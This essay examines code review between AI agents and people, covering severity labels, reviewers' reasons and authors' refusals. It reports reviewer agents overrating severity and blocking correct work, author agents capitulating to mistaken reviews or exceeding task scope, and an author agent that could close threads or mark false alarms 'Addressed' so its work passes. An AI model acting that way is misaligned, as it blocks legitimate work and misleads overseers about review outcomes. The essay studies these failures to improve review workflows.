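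An author inclined to agree would probably fix the bug anyway, so making comments non-blocking by default does her little harm. It may not help much either, because an agent that carries out every suggestion will carry out the optional ones too. The default helps an agent that obeys binding comments but uses its own judgement on optional ones. Current agents may well be like this, since the models that Jaiswal and colleagues tested often followed diagnoses they could recognise as wrong. But none of the capitulation experiments described earlier varied whether the criticism was binding, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

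For an author agent that gives in too easily, I'd still expect the Nixpkgs rule to work better than Google's default.

Requiring the code author to acknowledge every suggestion also ensures that they see a bug the reviewer forgot to label as blocking. This safeguard is weaker when the code author is an agent told to stand firm, because the agent is more likely to decline to fix the unlabelled bug.

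### Hard cases

Suppose the reviewer notices that a code comment in the exchange-rate change misspells "receive". He is right, but the error hardly matters. Under Conventional Comments, he can label it a "nitpick", which is non-blocking, or use the optional label "typo", which works like "todo" and marks a small but necessary change. When both author and reviewer are people, the sensible choice depends on whether another round of review would be worse than leaving the misspelling in. An author agent can correct it in seconds and usually should.

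Trivial comments become a problem when they pile up. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's AI review service, suggests reporting at most five nits per review and no new ones after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach a seventh round over style. Nits can also be wrong, so an author agent that applies every one because each edit takes little effort will sometimes damage working code. The "nit" label doesn't indicate that risk.

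Suppose the reviewer finds an old payment function in the same file that really can charge a customer twice. The problem is severe, but the author didn't cause it, and delaying her retry wouldn't protect any customers. Under an earlier Nixpkgs rule, which Lahfa and Gagarin added to *CONTRIBUTING*, the reviewer can fix the problem in a follow-up change or record it in an issue, but should not block the current change over it. If a related fix is essential to the current change, the reviewer should explain why it has to come first. That exception would apply if the new retry called the payment function, because the change would then make an old fault more dangerous.

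A reviewer who marks this bug "FYI", as Google does, correctly requires no fix in the current change but hides the bug's severity, and an agent that discards FYI comments would leave customers paying twice. Anthropic's service has a separate "Pre-existing" rating for bugs that the change did not introduce, so a program can send them to the issue tracker. An agreeable author agent may instead rewrite the payment function as part of the exchange-rate change. Qiu and Gill's author agent made a similar mistake when it added a function that its task didn't call for.

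If a reviewer marks every comment as blocking, the author can't tell which ones matter. Human projects discourage this partly by placing obligations on a reviewer who blocks a change. Nixpkgs requires the reviewer to stay available, and TYPO3 requires them to take responsibility for the patch. These obligations do little to deter a reviewer agent, which can answer at any hour and has no reputation to lose. A team of agents therefore needs other limits, such as requiring a reason for each blocking comment or letting someone other than the reviewer downgrade it. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare takes the second approach. It runs up to seven specialised reviewer agents on a change, and a coordinator agent judges the severity of their findings before posting a single review. However, if the coordinator runs on a model similar to the reviewers', it may overrate the same problems.

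### How accurate reviewer agents' severity ratings are

Labels suit agents because software can act on them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) sorts comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit into categories such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" and "Nitpick", using only simple text-matching rules. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb chose not to treat those categories as a severity scale. A label that is easy to read can still be wrong, and a merge gate would act on it anyway.

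Benchmarks of AI code review often don't test whether the labels are correct. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) had five models rate each finding critical, high, medium or low. They counted a finding as correct if it matched a known bug's file, approximate lines and type, and had another model decide unclear cases. They did not check the severity ratings. Similarly, the main score in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures whether a reviewer detects a known defect. A reviewer could score well on either benchmark even if it rated every finding critical.

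The most direct evidence on severity comes from security reports rather than code review. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports from people who had found software vulnerabilities. The models scored the severity of each report, and the researchers compared each score with the rating agreed by the vendor and the reporter. The best combination of model and prompt matched the agreed level for 49.58% of reports, about ten percentage points better than always answering "Medium". Most errors were overestimates. Every combination rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and when the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

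Feng and colleagues suggest a reason for this that also applies to code review. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high rating, but a low rating requires evidence that no worse route exists, which reports rarely provide. The models also treated possible harm as if it had happened. A reviewer agent that reasons this way would give the exchange-rate retry a high rating because retries *can* charge people twice, without checking whether this one handles payments.

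This test used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the ratings depend partly on judgement. A newer model made the same kind of error in a small follow-up. One report showed that a user could change an email address without a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10. The score fell to 4.2 when the report was restructured to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect. The follow-up tried this on only four reports, but a reviewer agent's comment could easily separate claims from observed effects too.

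Evidence from code review also suggests that reviewer agents would block too often. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, developers rejected 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments about functional defects as invalid, compared with 25.1% of its comments about maintainability. A severity scheme would usually rank functional defects higher, so the comments most likely to block a merge were also more often wrong. The data end in September 2025 and cover only the roughly 9% of comments that got a reply, which may over-represent comments that annoyed someone.

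Farrag cites a 2026 test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. Each model rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. The choice of model therefore matters, and a team can't assume that a model that catches nearly every bug will accept correct work. Longer instructions may not solve the problem, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more.

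### Whether review products can block a merge

Several current AI review products can block a merge, but usually don't by default. Anthropic's service rates findings "Important", "Nit" or "Pre-existing", and its check always finishes with a neutral result, which doesn't block a merge on GitHub. It also publishes a machine-readable count for each rating, so a team can build its own gate that fails if there are any Important findings. Teams can redefine "Important" in a file of review instructions.

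CodeRabbit can request changes when it has blocking findings and approve once the author has dealt with them, and a team can set the lowest severity that stops an automatic approval. This feature is off by default. If a team turns it on and later turns it off, existing blocks remain until someone dismisses them by hand. CodeRabbit also runs separate checks before a merge, which only warn by default, and it advises teams to start new checks in that mode. Another vendor, Qodex, lets a finding fail its check only if the tool has verified the bug and the finding meets the team's severity threshold. Requiring verification seems safer than relying on severity alone, since a plausible but imaginary bug can easily get a high rating.

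GitHub's Copilot rates its comments High, Medium or Low, and by default its reviews neither approve a change nor request changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number a change requires. If they do, and a project needs one approval and nobody else is reviewing, Copilot can hold up a change by not approving it.

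Cloudflare ties blocking to written rules as well as severity. Its AI reviewer checks changes against the company's engineering standards, which separate "should" rules from "must" rules. Breaking a "must" rule can block a change only once the company has decided to enforce the standard containing that rule. Other findings remain recommendations. The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, about 7%. People therefore decide in advance which rules can block a merge, though the agent still decides whether a change breaks one.

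An author who disagrees with one of these reviewers may not be able to argue with it. GitHub warns that Copilot can't see replies to its comments and may repeat a comment that someone has already dismissed. A reply to one of Claude's inline comments doesn't prompt a response. If a team blocks merges based on either reviewer's findings, an author agent with a good objection has to change the code or find a person or another agent who can override the reviewer.

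## The reviewer's duty to give reasons

An author can only judge a request if she knows the reviewer's reason for it. If the reviewer writes only "Remove the retry," she has nothing to check, but if he adds that it could charge the customer twice, she can look for a payment in the function and see that there is none. Most review guides therefore call for reasons, but they differ in how firmly they do so and in how they treat an objection without one.

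### Rules from weakest to strongest

Google has the weakest rule. Under the heading "Explain Why", it tells reviewers "You don't always need to include this information" and suggests a bit more explanation where it seems appropriate. In its example of a bad comment, the reviewer asks why the author used threads when they obviously bring no benefit. In the good version, the reviewer writes that the threads add complexity without any performance gain he can see. The good version is more polite. It is also easier to answer, because an author who has measured a gain can post the figures.

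Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, tells reviewers in *Respectful Code Reviews* not to write "This is wrong" but to "explain at least what the right way looks like", and preferably why the author should do it differently. Chromium argues that a bad change usually means one person has information that the other lacks.

Nixpkgs expects a reviewer who blocks a change to stay available for discussion, but Walther's rule doesn't require a written reason. The author has to ask for one, which doesn't work when the reviewer is a program like Copilot that can't see replies.

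Reviewers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, oppose a change by posting "NACK", short for negative acknowledgement. The project's contributing guide, *Add CONTRIBUTING.md* (2015), required "sound technical justification" for a NACK and allowed people to disregard one that came without reasoning. A later edit to the guide, *doc* (2019), asked only for "a rationale" but still allowed people to disregard a NACK without one. A NACK cannot formally stop a merge, but ryanofsky (2026), in *RFC*, a proposal for a new kind of NACK, notes that maintainers typically expect the author to address any substantive concern in it before merging.

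The strongest rule comes from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. When its projects vote on a code change, a −1 from a qualified voter is a veto that nobody can overrule. The voter must supply "a technical justification showing why the change is bad", such as a security exposure or a loss of performance. A veto without one "is invalid and has no weight". The foundation says this rule is meant to prevent capricious vetoes. It also describes a vote of −0.5 for people who dislike an idea but can find no rational justification, so they can object without stopping the change.

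Nobody can overrule a valid veto, so it matters a lot who decides whether a justification counts. The rules of one Apache Software Foundation project let other people confirm the validity of a challenged veto. But suppose a reviewer vetoes the exchange-rate change with the technical but false claim that a retry could charge the customer twice. A false claim can't show that the change is bad, yet the foundation's voting page sets out no procedure for testing whether a justification is true. The rule requiring a justification reliably removes only vetoes given without any reason, which reviewer agents almost never post.

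The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, reviews documents rather than code, but it has more detailed rules about what a blocking objection must contain. Members of its steering group, the IESG, can hold up a draft standard with a ballot position called "Discuss". Under IESG (2025), they must post a self-contained explanation at the same time as the objection. According to an older IETF guidance page, the reasons should be "clear and actionable" and preferably include a suggested fix.

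The steering group also publishes a list of acceptable grounds, which Nottingham (2023), in *DISCUSS Criteria*, copied into a proposal to put the list under the wider community's control. A member may block a draft that would create serious security holes, or one so vague that two companies' implementations probably wouldn't work together. A member may not block over style, or over a preference between technically sound approaches. Some of the other exclusions would suit code review by agents:

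- A member can't object now and promise the reason later, which the list calls an "IOU".
- A member can't paste in an outsider's review without being able to defend it. A developer who forwards an AI reviewer's finding without understanding it would break this rule.
- A member shouldn't raise new problems in unchanged text that the same member has already reviewed, since "Review is potentially an endless process". A reviewer agent that reads the same diff five times can easily produce five different lists of complaints.

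### What counts as a reason

Suppose the author's function makes three attempts without pausing between them, and the reviewer asks the author to add pauses. The reviewer could support that request with a demonstrated fault, a written rule, a design principle or a preference.

| Kind of reason | The reviewer's comment | What the author can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrated fault | "Wait between attempts. When I cut the network for one second, all three attempts failed within 50 milliseconds." | Whether the same thing happens when she cuts the network |
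| Written rule | "Wait between attempts. Rule 12 of our networking guide requires a delay before every retry." | Whether the rule exists and covers this function |
| Design principle | "Wait between attempts. A client shouldn't add load to a service that is already struggling." | Whether a few small requests could matter to this service |
| Preference | "Wait between attempts. I find immediate retries ugly." | Nothing |

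A demonstrated fault can convince an author who doesn't trust the reviewer at all, because she can reproduce it. A rule takes only a moment to look up, though she still has to decide whether it applies. A principle leaves more to judgement, and people who accept it can disagree about a particular case. A stated preference is still useful, because she then knows she can probably decline the change.

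All four comments make the same request, and it is a good one because the change was meant to survive a one-second outage. A weak reason therefore doesn't prove a request is wrong. If the reviewer had asked for the pause because "retries can charge customers twice", the author should have rejected that reason and added the pause anyway.

Readers can also mistake a described fault for a demonstrated one. A reviewer who writes only "This could charge the customer twice" has imagined a scenario without naming an order that the shop would bill twice or a line that takes a payment.

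Real reviewers use a wider range of reasons. *Explaining Explanations* (Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts 298 explained comments from Google-hosted open-source projects into seven kinds. In 40% of them, the reviewer stated a problem with the code, and in 25%, the benefit of the suggested change. Rules accounted for 10%, personal preferences for 9% and predictions about future changes for 3%. The rest pointed to similar code or described a what-if scenario. Even within one kind, some comments can be much easier for an author to check than others. One reviewer asked for the name `PowerButton` because the code contained no symbol called `power_button`, which the author could confirm with a search. The comment "I think *ExpectContainsAuthIntent* is a little clearer", which the researchers counted as a benefit, gives the author only the reviewer's taste to go on.

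### How often reviewers explain themselves

Reviewers often leave the reason out. Widyasari and colleagues read the opening comments of 793 threads from the same projects and found that 42% contained a suggestion with no explanation, 48% contained some explanation, and 10% contained neither. Experienced and novice reviewers explained about equally often, though experienced ones drew on a wider range of reasons. Leaving out the reason isn't always a failure of duty. One reviewer's whole comment was "ASSERT", meaning that the author should replace one test command with another, and a colleague who knows both commands may need nothing more. But in another thread, a reviewer wrote only "Let's remove this", the author asked why, and the reviewer had to give the reason in a second round.

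AI reviewers almost always give a reason. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on Python projects. The language model they used to detect explanations found one in about 99% of the comments it labelled. The agents' comments averaged 790 characters, compared with 190 in the earlier study of human reviewers.

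*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in 278,790 review threads from 300 open-source projects. On human-written code, AI reviewers named a weakness and proposed a fix, without asking a question, in 88% of their opening comments, compared with 31% for human reviewers. People asked something in about 43% of their comments and AI reviewers in about 4%. A reviewer who isn't sure of his reason can honestly ask "Does this function ever take a payment?", and people seem to do this far more often. The AI reviewers therefore gave more reasons, but they pointed the author less often to existing code or documentation that he could follow up.

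Reviewers seem to give reasons least often when the author needs them most, after a project rejects the whole change. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) examines the discussions of 654 pull requests that were closed without merging, 109 from human developers and 109 from each of five coding agents. In 67.9% of them, nobody left clear feedback about why. The figure was 69.0% for agent-written changes and 62.4% for human ones, a small gap for samples of this size. Among the agents, it ranged from 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code to 82.6% for Codex and Cursor.

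The 67.9% includes some changes that authors closed themselves, without any discussion, on the day they opened them, so the share that reviewers silently rejected is smaller. The researchers put known experiments with coding agents in a separate category, but an experiment that its author dropped without comment would still count toward the 67.9%. Even so, an agent that searches a project's history to learn what its maintainers reject will often find no reason there.

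### Whether explanations affect acceptance

Individual threads show that a reason can change an author's mind. In one that Widyasari and colleagues describe, a reviewer asked the author to declare a variable in a second place so that the programming language would recognise it. When the author questioned this, the reviewer cited the project's rule that developers must always declare such variables, and the author made the change. But the researchers kept only comments that a filter classed as useful, largely because the author acted on them, so we can't tell from their data whether explained comments succeed more often.

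Zhong and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about people. Code authors adopted 75.8% of human suggestions when the comment mainly explained a concept or convention or pointed to a resource, compared with 59.2% when it was about improving the code. The explanations may have persuaded authors, or reviewers may explain conventions mostly when the fix is easy and undisputed.

Giving a reason seems to make little difference to how useful an AI reviewer's comment is. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person closed its thread or reported fixing the problem. By that measure, 83.7% of the comments with no explanation were useful, against about 70% of the rest. The comparison makes the unexplained comments look better than they are, because 89% of them concerned surface matters such as documentation, layout and names. Among comments about functional faults, explanations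 had no significant effect, but only 16 of those comments lacked one.

The kind of reason mattered slightly. Citing a rule raised the odds that a comment was useful by about 14%, and giving a benefit or an example raised them by 8% or 9%. Including code that the author could apply directly raised the odds by 62%. The researchers' statistical model predicted outcomes only a little better than chance, so most of what decides these outcomes isn't in their data. The large effect of ready-made code is slightly worrying for author agents, because a fix that takes one click to apply is easier to accept whether or not it is right.

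A closed thread is weak evidence that the author agreed, as the previous section explained. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting a suggestion as adopted only if similar code replaced the original and survived to the merge. Authors adopted 56.5% of suggestions from human reviewers but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers, despite their explanations.

### The argument for requiring reasons

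The case for the duty rests on three premises:

1. A reason lets the author check the reviewer's claim.
2. Having to write a reason deters careless objections.
3. A written reason helps people who later ask why the code is the way it is.

If these three assumptions hold, reviewers should give a reason whenever they ask for something that isn't obvious, and certainly whenever they block a change. All three are plausible for people but less so for agents, to varying degrees.

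A reason only helps an author who checks it, and author agents may treat the presence of a reason as proof. In the study of dice problems described earlier, a wrong suggestion did much more damage when it came with a worked solution. Requiring an explanation with every review comment might similarly make mistaken comments more persuasive. Leaving the reason out isn't safer, though. When a complaint named no failing case, Bui's agents lost confidence in correct and incorrect work about equally. So the author agent needs both a specific claim and an instruction to test it before editing.

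The author also has to be able to check the claim. If the reviewer says that a partner's server rejects repeated requests, an agent author that can see only the repository cannot check this, so the reviewer should attach the server's log or documentation.

**Deterring careless objections.** Suppose a reviewer posts a comment only when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing it. If *p* is the chance that he is right, *b* the time a correct comment would save and *c* the time he needs to write the reason, he comments when

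*pb* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*b*

If a reason takes three minutes to write, a reviewer has to be at least 60% sure of a minor point that would save five minutes for it to be worth writing. For a bug that would waste an hour, 5% is enough. So even among people, the effort of writing mostly holds back trivial comments. It does little to stop doubtful warnings about serious bugs, and perhaps it shouldn't.

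If a model writes the same reason in one second, the threshold for the minor point falls from 60% to about 0.3%, so having to give a reason hardly deters the model. An agent also doesn't risk looking foolish, as a colleague would. Asking for more explanation could even backfire, given the earlier warning that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often.

Widyasari and colleagues showed that reasons were already easy to generate by 2023. They gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, real review comments and asked it to rewrite each one with a particular kind of reason, such as a rule or a future implication. It produced the requested kind in 88 of 90 cases, and evaluators rated the results as clear and informative. The original comments were mostly sound, so the study didn't test whether ChatGPT could defend false ones. But it does show that the kind of reason in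 a model's comment may reflect the prompt rather than what led to the objection.

In one failed case, a reviewer had asked for the name `tmp` instead of `TMP`, to follow a naming convention. When asked to support this with a similar example from the code, ChatGPT wrote that `tmp` would be easier to tell apart from a future variable called `tmp2`. The evaluators saw no such advantage. Similar examples produced more errors than any other kind of reason, perhaps because the model had to point to something that really existed. There were so few errors overall that this difference is only a hint.

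Chromium argues that a reviewer who asks "why" helps later readers by leaving them a written record. Google is more sceptical of explanations that stay in the review tool, because people who read the code later won't see them. It usually wants the author to rewrite unclear code, or sometimes to add a comment.

This premise may be stronger for agents than for people, because an agent starting a new task remembers nothing of last month's review unless someone recorded the reason where it will look. Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 threads in which developers had replied to an AI reviewer without closing the thread. The most common reason for refusal, given in 112 threads, was that the developers had written the code that way on purpose. The reviewer might not have made some of those comments if the developers had recorded their purpose in the repository.

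False reasons last as long as true ones once they are written down. If an author agent gives in to a mistaken reviewer and writes "no retry here, because it could charge customers twice" next to the function, the next agent will probably treat the comment as fact. A team should therefore save a reason only after somebody has confirmed it.

### Reasons that an author agent can check

An agent can write a plausible paragraph for any objection, so a rule for reviewer agents has to require evidence that is harder to produce for a false objection than for a true one. This could be the line where the fault occurs, an input that triggers it, or the text of the rule or specification clause that the code breaks. The strictest version requires a failing test. Human reviewers should ideally supply this evidence too, but even an unsupported explanation takes a person some effort to write.

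For the missing pause, a reviewer agent could write:

```
issue (blocking): All three attempts can fail in one short outage.

Where: fetch_rates, lines 41-47
Input: network unavailable for one second
Result: three failures within 50 ms, then an error
Expected: rates load once the network returns
```

The author agent can run this case and check the result. For the double-charge complaint, the reviewer agent would have to fill in the same fields with a line that takes a payment and an order that gets billed twice, and neither exists. It could invent them, but a program can quickly check whether a file, line or rule is real, and can often run the input as well. Cynthia and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that warned a change had deleted required Java setup steps and would break the build. A developer answered that the steps had never existed. If the reviewer had been required to quote the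 deleted lines, a program could have rejected the comment before anyone read it.

Qiu and Gill's system reviewed code better after new prompts made its critic cite code or state that it had none to cite, which is some evidence that this kind of rule helps.

A real citation can still support a false claim. A reviewer agent might accurately quote the retry on line 43 and a company rule that forbids repeating payment requests. A program would confirm both quotations, but the objection would still be wrong because the function doesn't request payments. Somebody has to judge whether the rule applies. The citations only narrow the dispute to that question, which the code's author can answer quickly.

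The bigger drawback of a strict rule is that some real problems are hard to demonstrate. Two processes may interfere with each other once in a million runs, or a design may make next year's feature painful to add. Apache gives an unjustified veto no weight, which would be too harsh here if it meant that nobody read the concern. A better default is to let a reviewer agent raise such a concern as a non-blocking comment, marked as unconfirmed, with a note of what evidence would settle it. The author or another agent can then look for that evidence. If the possible harm is severe, such as a leak of customer data, the team may prefer to hold the merge while someone investigates.

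## The author's duty to answer and right to refuse

Once the reviewer has given a reason, the author owes an answer. Google tells her to first consider whether the reviewer is correct. If she can't tell, the reviewer probably needs to clarify the comment. She may know something the reviewer doesn't, so if she has thought about it and still believes she is right, she can explain why her way is better for the codebase or its users.

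Google warns that human authors who have just finished a change can "reflexively think the comments are wrong", and tells them to step back however certain they feel. Most author agents have the opposite bias and tend to agree with the reviewer, sometimes even with a diagnosis they would call wrong if asked, as Jaiswal and colleagues found. A workflow should therefore probably require the author agent to write down whether the reviewer is correct before it edits anything.

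Asking for clarification is the easiest step to skip, because an author can carry out a request without understanding it. O'Neill (2017), in *Code Health*, a Google tip sheet, warned against this and advised authors who don't follow the reasoning behind a comment to go and find the reviewer. Agents need the warning more than people do, since a model can produce a plausible edit for almost any request. They also need a reviewer that replies, and some review products don't reply.

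### No silent closing

*Jetpack Code Review Etiquette*, a guide for the AndroidX family of code libraries for Android apps, has one of the clearest statements of the author's duty. The author must follow up on every comment, either by making the suggested change and marking the comment done or by stating why she chose not to. The guide's example of a refusal is "this value can never be X, so the check is not required". She may not ignore a comment and mark it resolved. If she and the reviewer settle the matter elsewhere, she records the decision in the thread. GitLab has a softer version, asking authors to "try to respond to every comment" and to close only the threads they have fully addressed.

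The rule lets the author refuse but requires her to do it in writing, so that someone can notice a wrongful refusal. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, a 2023 study of the open-source communities OpenStack and Qt, found that 29.9% of the security defects reviewers had pointed out went into the codebase unresolved, mainly because the author disagreed. Some of those authors may have been right. But some comments drew neither a reply nor an edit, so a later reader can't judge whether the author was right to refuse them.

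### The four answers

An author who has made up her mind can answer a comment in four ways. Each row of the table below uses a different comment on the exchange-rate change.

| Answer | The reviewer's comment | The author's reply | What the reviewer should check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix | "All three attempts fail within 50 milliseconds." | "Added a delay between attempts." | Whether the function now survives a one-second outage |
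| Clarify the code | "What does `n` count?" | "Renamed it `max_attempts`." | Whether the name is right and the behaviour is unchanged |
| Decline with a reason | "This could charge the customer twice." | "The function only reads rates and takes no payment." | Whether that is true |
| Defer | "The old payment function in this file can charge twice." | "Filed as a bug and assigned to me." | Whether the bug report exists and can wait |

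It takes some care to tell the four kinds of response apart. An author who accepts the problem but rejects the proposed remedy, for example by choosing a shorter delay than the reviewer suggested, has still made a fix if the failing case now passes. An edit that changes what the code does isn't a clarification, even if the author calls it tidying up. "Good point, will look into it" doesn't count as any of the four, because it doesn't commit the author to anything and, unlike a refusal, gives the reviewer no reasoning to evaluate.

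Review tools record these distinctions only roughly. Gerrit has two quick replies, "Done" and "Ack", and both close the thread. In *Meaning of review patch comment ACK and DONE*, Muir (2019) didn't know which to use after agreeing with an author to leave a change alone and open a new issue. Another user explained that "Done" means the author made the suggested change, while "Ack" means agreement that the code needs no change. "Ack" therefore covers both a refusal that the reviewer accepts and a deferral.

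In August, GitHub (2026) added a menu for closing Copilot's comments as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". The last two options distinguish a sound suggestion that the author doesn't want from a false claim, which helps anyone measuring how often the reviewer is right. An author agent could distort that measurement by making a harmless edit to satisfy a false alarm and selecting "Addressed", because the false alarm would then look like a correct comment.

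### How people refuse an AI reviewer

The July 2026 study by Cynthia and colleagues shows how human authors use these answers when the reviewer is a machine. It covers comments from 341 active projects, each with at least 1,000 stars and 50 contributors. Someone closed the thread on 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 threads left open had a reply, so about 27% of all the comments were neither closed nor answered. Authors may have fixed some of those problems without replying, but most evidently didn't feel they owed a machine the courtesy AndroidX requires towards a colleague.

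The change's author had replied in 655 of the open threads. The researchers read 470 of these threads and sorted all but four into categories based on the author's reply.

| The author's answer | Threads | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the comment without closing the thread | 114 | "Fixed" |
| The code is deliberate | 112 | "Desired behaviour, only shouldn't exist on next load." |
| The suggestion is wrong | 67 | An AI reviewer raised a grammar issue, but the message was already in the singular |
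| Disagreement, or doubt about the claim | 39 | "I don't think there's a bug here" |
| Needs more discussion | 36 | "You're right, we need to handle this. Any suggestions?" |
| Someone else should handle it | 31 | A request that the agent make the fix itself |
| Later | 25 | "will revisit this when i have info about the bulk endpoints" |
| An acceptable trade-off | 19 | "this is fine for now" |
| The code already handles it | 12 | "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." |
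| The comment is worthless | 11 | "go home copilot you're drunk" |

By this count, 248 of the 470 replies, or 53%, were refusals of some kind. Twelve of the replies in the "disagreement" row only questioned the claim, for instance by asking the agent to check again. The sample leaves out every closed thread and every unanswered comment, so 53% isn't a refusal rate for AI review in general. In the paper's table, core developers, meaning the most active fifth of each project's contributors, wrote 72% of the 112 replies in the category for intentional design decisions. The paper's summary instead states that developers rejected "over 72%" of comments because of such decisions, which the table doesn't support.

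Core developers defended their code as deliberate in 29% of their sampled replies, compared with 17% for everyone else. They called suggestions wrong less often (11% against 19%). The researchers' explanation is that anyone can spot a false claim, but knowing that odd-looking code is intentional takes familiarity with the project. An author agent that wrote the code earlier in the same session may have that knowledge. An agent that takes over someone else's change is like a newcomer, and can refute a claim about what the code does much more safely than a claim about what it should do.

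Most of the quoted refusals are one sentence long, and the good ones contain a fact. "4 lines above is the check" points the reviewer to a specific place in the file. "I don't think there's a bug here" gives only the author's opinion, which might be enough from a respected colleague but is worth little from an agent. The study didn't test whether the refusals were correct, so it is better evidence of what a refusal looks like than of when to make one.

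### Who may close the thread

On many projects, closing a thread collapses it and lets the change merge, so it matters who may do it. Since GitHub's *Update conversation resolution permissions* (2018), the author of a pull request or anyone with write access can close its threads. But people disagree on what closing means, and a GitLab feature request, *Improve 'Resolve Thread' Lifecycle for MR Comments*, describes three incompatible habits. Some authors close a thread to tick off an item on their own list. Others close it to tell the reviewer they have pushed a fix. A third group thinks only the reviewer should close it, after checking the fix or accepting the reason for not making one.

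Gerrit's users argued over the third view. Stenborg (2019), in *Making Done button not checking Resolved by default*, wanted "Done" to leave the thread open until the reviewer had confirmed the fix. He called this an "extra safety mechanism" against reviewers who never look at how the author handled their comments. Ben Rohlfs, replying for Gerrit, refused even to make it an option, because authors normally close threads and a tool that behaved differently on each project would confuse people. Another participant described a compromise in which the author marks the comment done, but the reviewer's −1 vote stays on the change until the reviewer removes it.

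Gerrit later made its merge rules stricter without changing who can close comment threads. *Block submitting changes with unresolved comments for new sites by default* (Kempin, 2024) prevents new installations from merging a change that has open threads. One stated purpose is to stop authors from accidentally leaving comments unaddressed. A contributor to the OpenDev mailing list objected that anyone can close any thread in Gerrit, which makes the requirement trivial to meet. The objection is correct, but the requirement still helps an honest author who forgets a comment. It does not stop an author agent from closing threads to finish its task.

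Some tools now automate every step from review comment to closed thread. With GitLab's *[Beta] Resolve diff discussions with Duo*, a user clicks a button and the company's AI reads the comment, edits the code, commits the edit, posts an explanation and closes the thread. GitLab justifies this by saying that the reviewer has often already found the problem and described the fix, so "the remaining work is mechanical". That holds only if the comment is right. A person who clicks the button has presumably considered whether it is, but nobody has if another agent triggers the same sequence.

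One sensible rule lets the author agent close a thread when a test confirms the fix, but leaves refusals open for someone else to close. *Let Reviewers Resolve Threads*, a published rule for code authors, similarly allows authors to close only threads whose resolution is mechanical and unambiguous. Without a limit like this, an author agent could refuse a comment and then rule on its own refusal. But a reviewer agent that never accepts a refusal can keep the thread open forever, so the team also needs a way to settle deadlocks.

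Even a test can detect faults only in the cases it covers. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* reports an experiment on 441 artificial review histories, built from small Python programs with known faults. In one example, a function should reject every quantity that isn't positive, and the reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The author adds a check that rejects negative numbers but not zero, so a test of −3 passes although the fault remains.

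When a fault was still there, a rule that counted a comment as settled once the commented lines had changed missed it 73% of the time across the histories. Running only the reviewer's example missed it 37% of the time, and running three different test cases missed it 11% of the time. Some faults came back in later edits, and rerunning the three test cases whenever relevant code changed caught 80% of these. The experiment deliberately included many partial fixes and relapses, so the percentages don't show how common either is in real projects. They do support keeping the test that closed a thread and running it again before the merge.

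### "I'll clean it up later"

Google discourages the fourth answer, deferral. According to eng-practices' *Handling pushback in code reviews*, authors often promise to tidy the code in a later change to avoid another round of review. Some do so immediately, but the clean-up becomes less likely as time passes, and authors who don't do it right after the merge usually never do. Google attributes this to the clean-up getting lost among other work, not to irresponsibility. Reviewers should therefore usually insist that the author tidy the code before the merge.

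Google allows two exceptions. In an emergency, the author can merge code that adds complexity and clean it up afterwards. If the change exposes a problem in the surrounding code that she can't address now, she should file a bug and assign it to herself, and she can leave a "TODO" comment that refers to the bug. GitLab allows authors to add such comments only if a reviewer requires them, and each comment must link to an issue. It also expects the author to agree on any follow-up work with the maintainer.

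Google bases its account on experience and gives no figures. The replies that Cynthia and colleagues collected are consistent with its account. Of the 25 authors who postponed a suggestion, 21 gave no definite plan and only 4 named a future pull request.

Agents don't forget follow-up work because they are busy, as people sometimes do. GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that hands a review comment to a coding agent, which can put the fix in the current pull request or open a new one. A team could start the follow-up as soon as it merges the original change. However, an agent will forget the follow-up if its session ends without a recorded task, whereas a person might still remember it later.

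A rough calculation shows how much depends on the follow-up actually happening. Let *d* be the cost of holding up the change for another round of review, *r* the extra cost of doing the clean-up as a separate change, *h* the cost of never doing it, and *q* the probability that the follow-up happens. Deferring is cheaper when

*d* > *qr* + (1 − *q*)*h*

Suppose cleaning up the code in another review round takes two hours, doing it later in a separate change takes one, and never doing it wastes ten. If the author follows up half the time, deferring takes 5.5 hours on average, so she should clean up now. Deferring is better only if the follow-up is at least 89% likely, which an automatically assigned agent could plausibly achieve.

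But agents also make it easier to clean up now. If another round of review takes five minutes, *d* may fall below *r*, and then deferring isn't worthwhile even when the follow-up is certain. The remaining reason to defer is mostly scope. A repair to the old payment function belongs in its own change, where a reviewer can examine it separately and the team can undo it without losing the retry.

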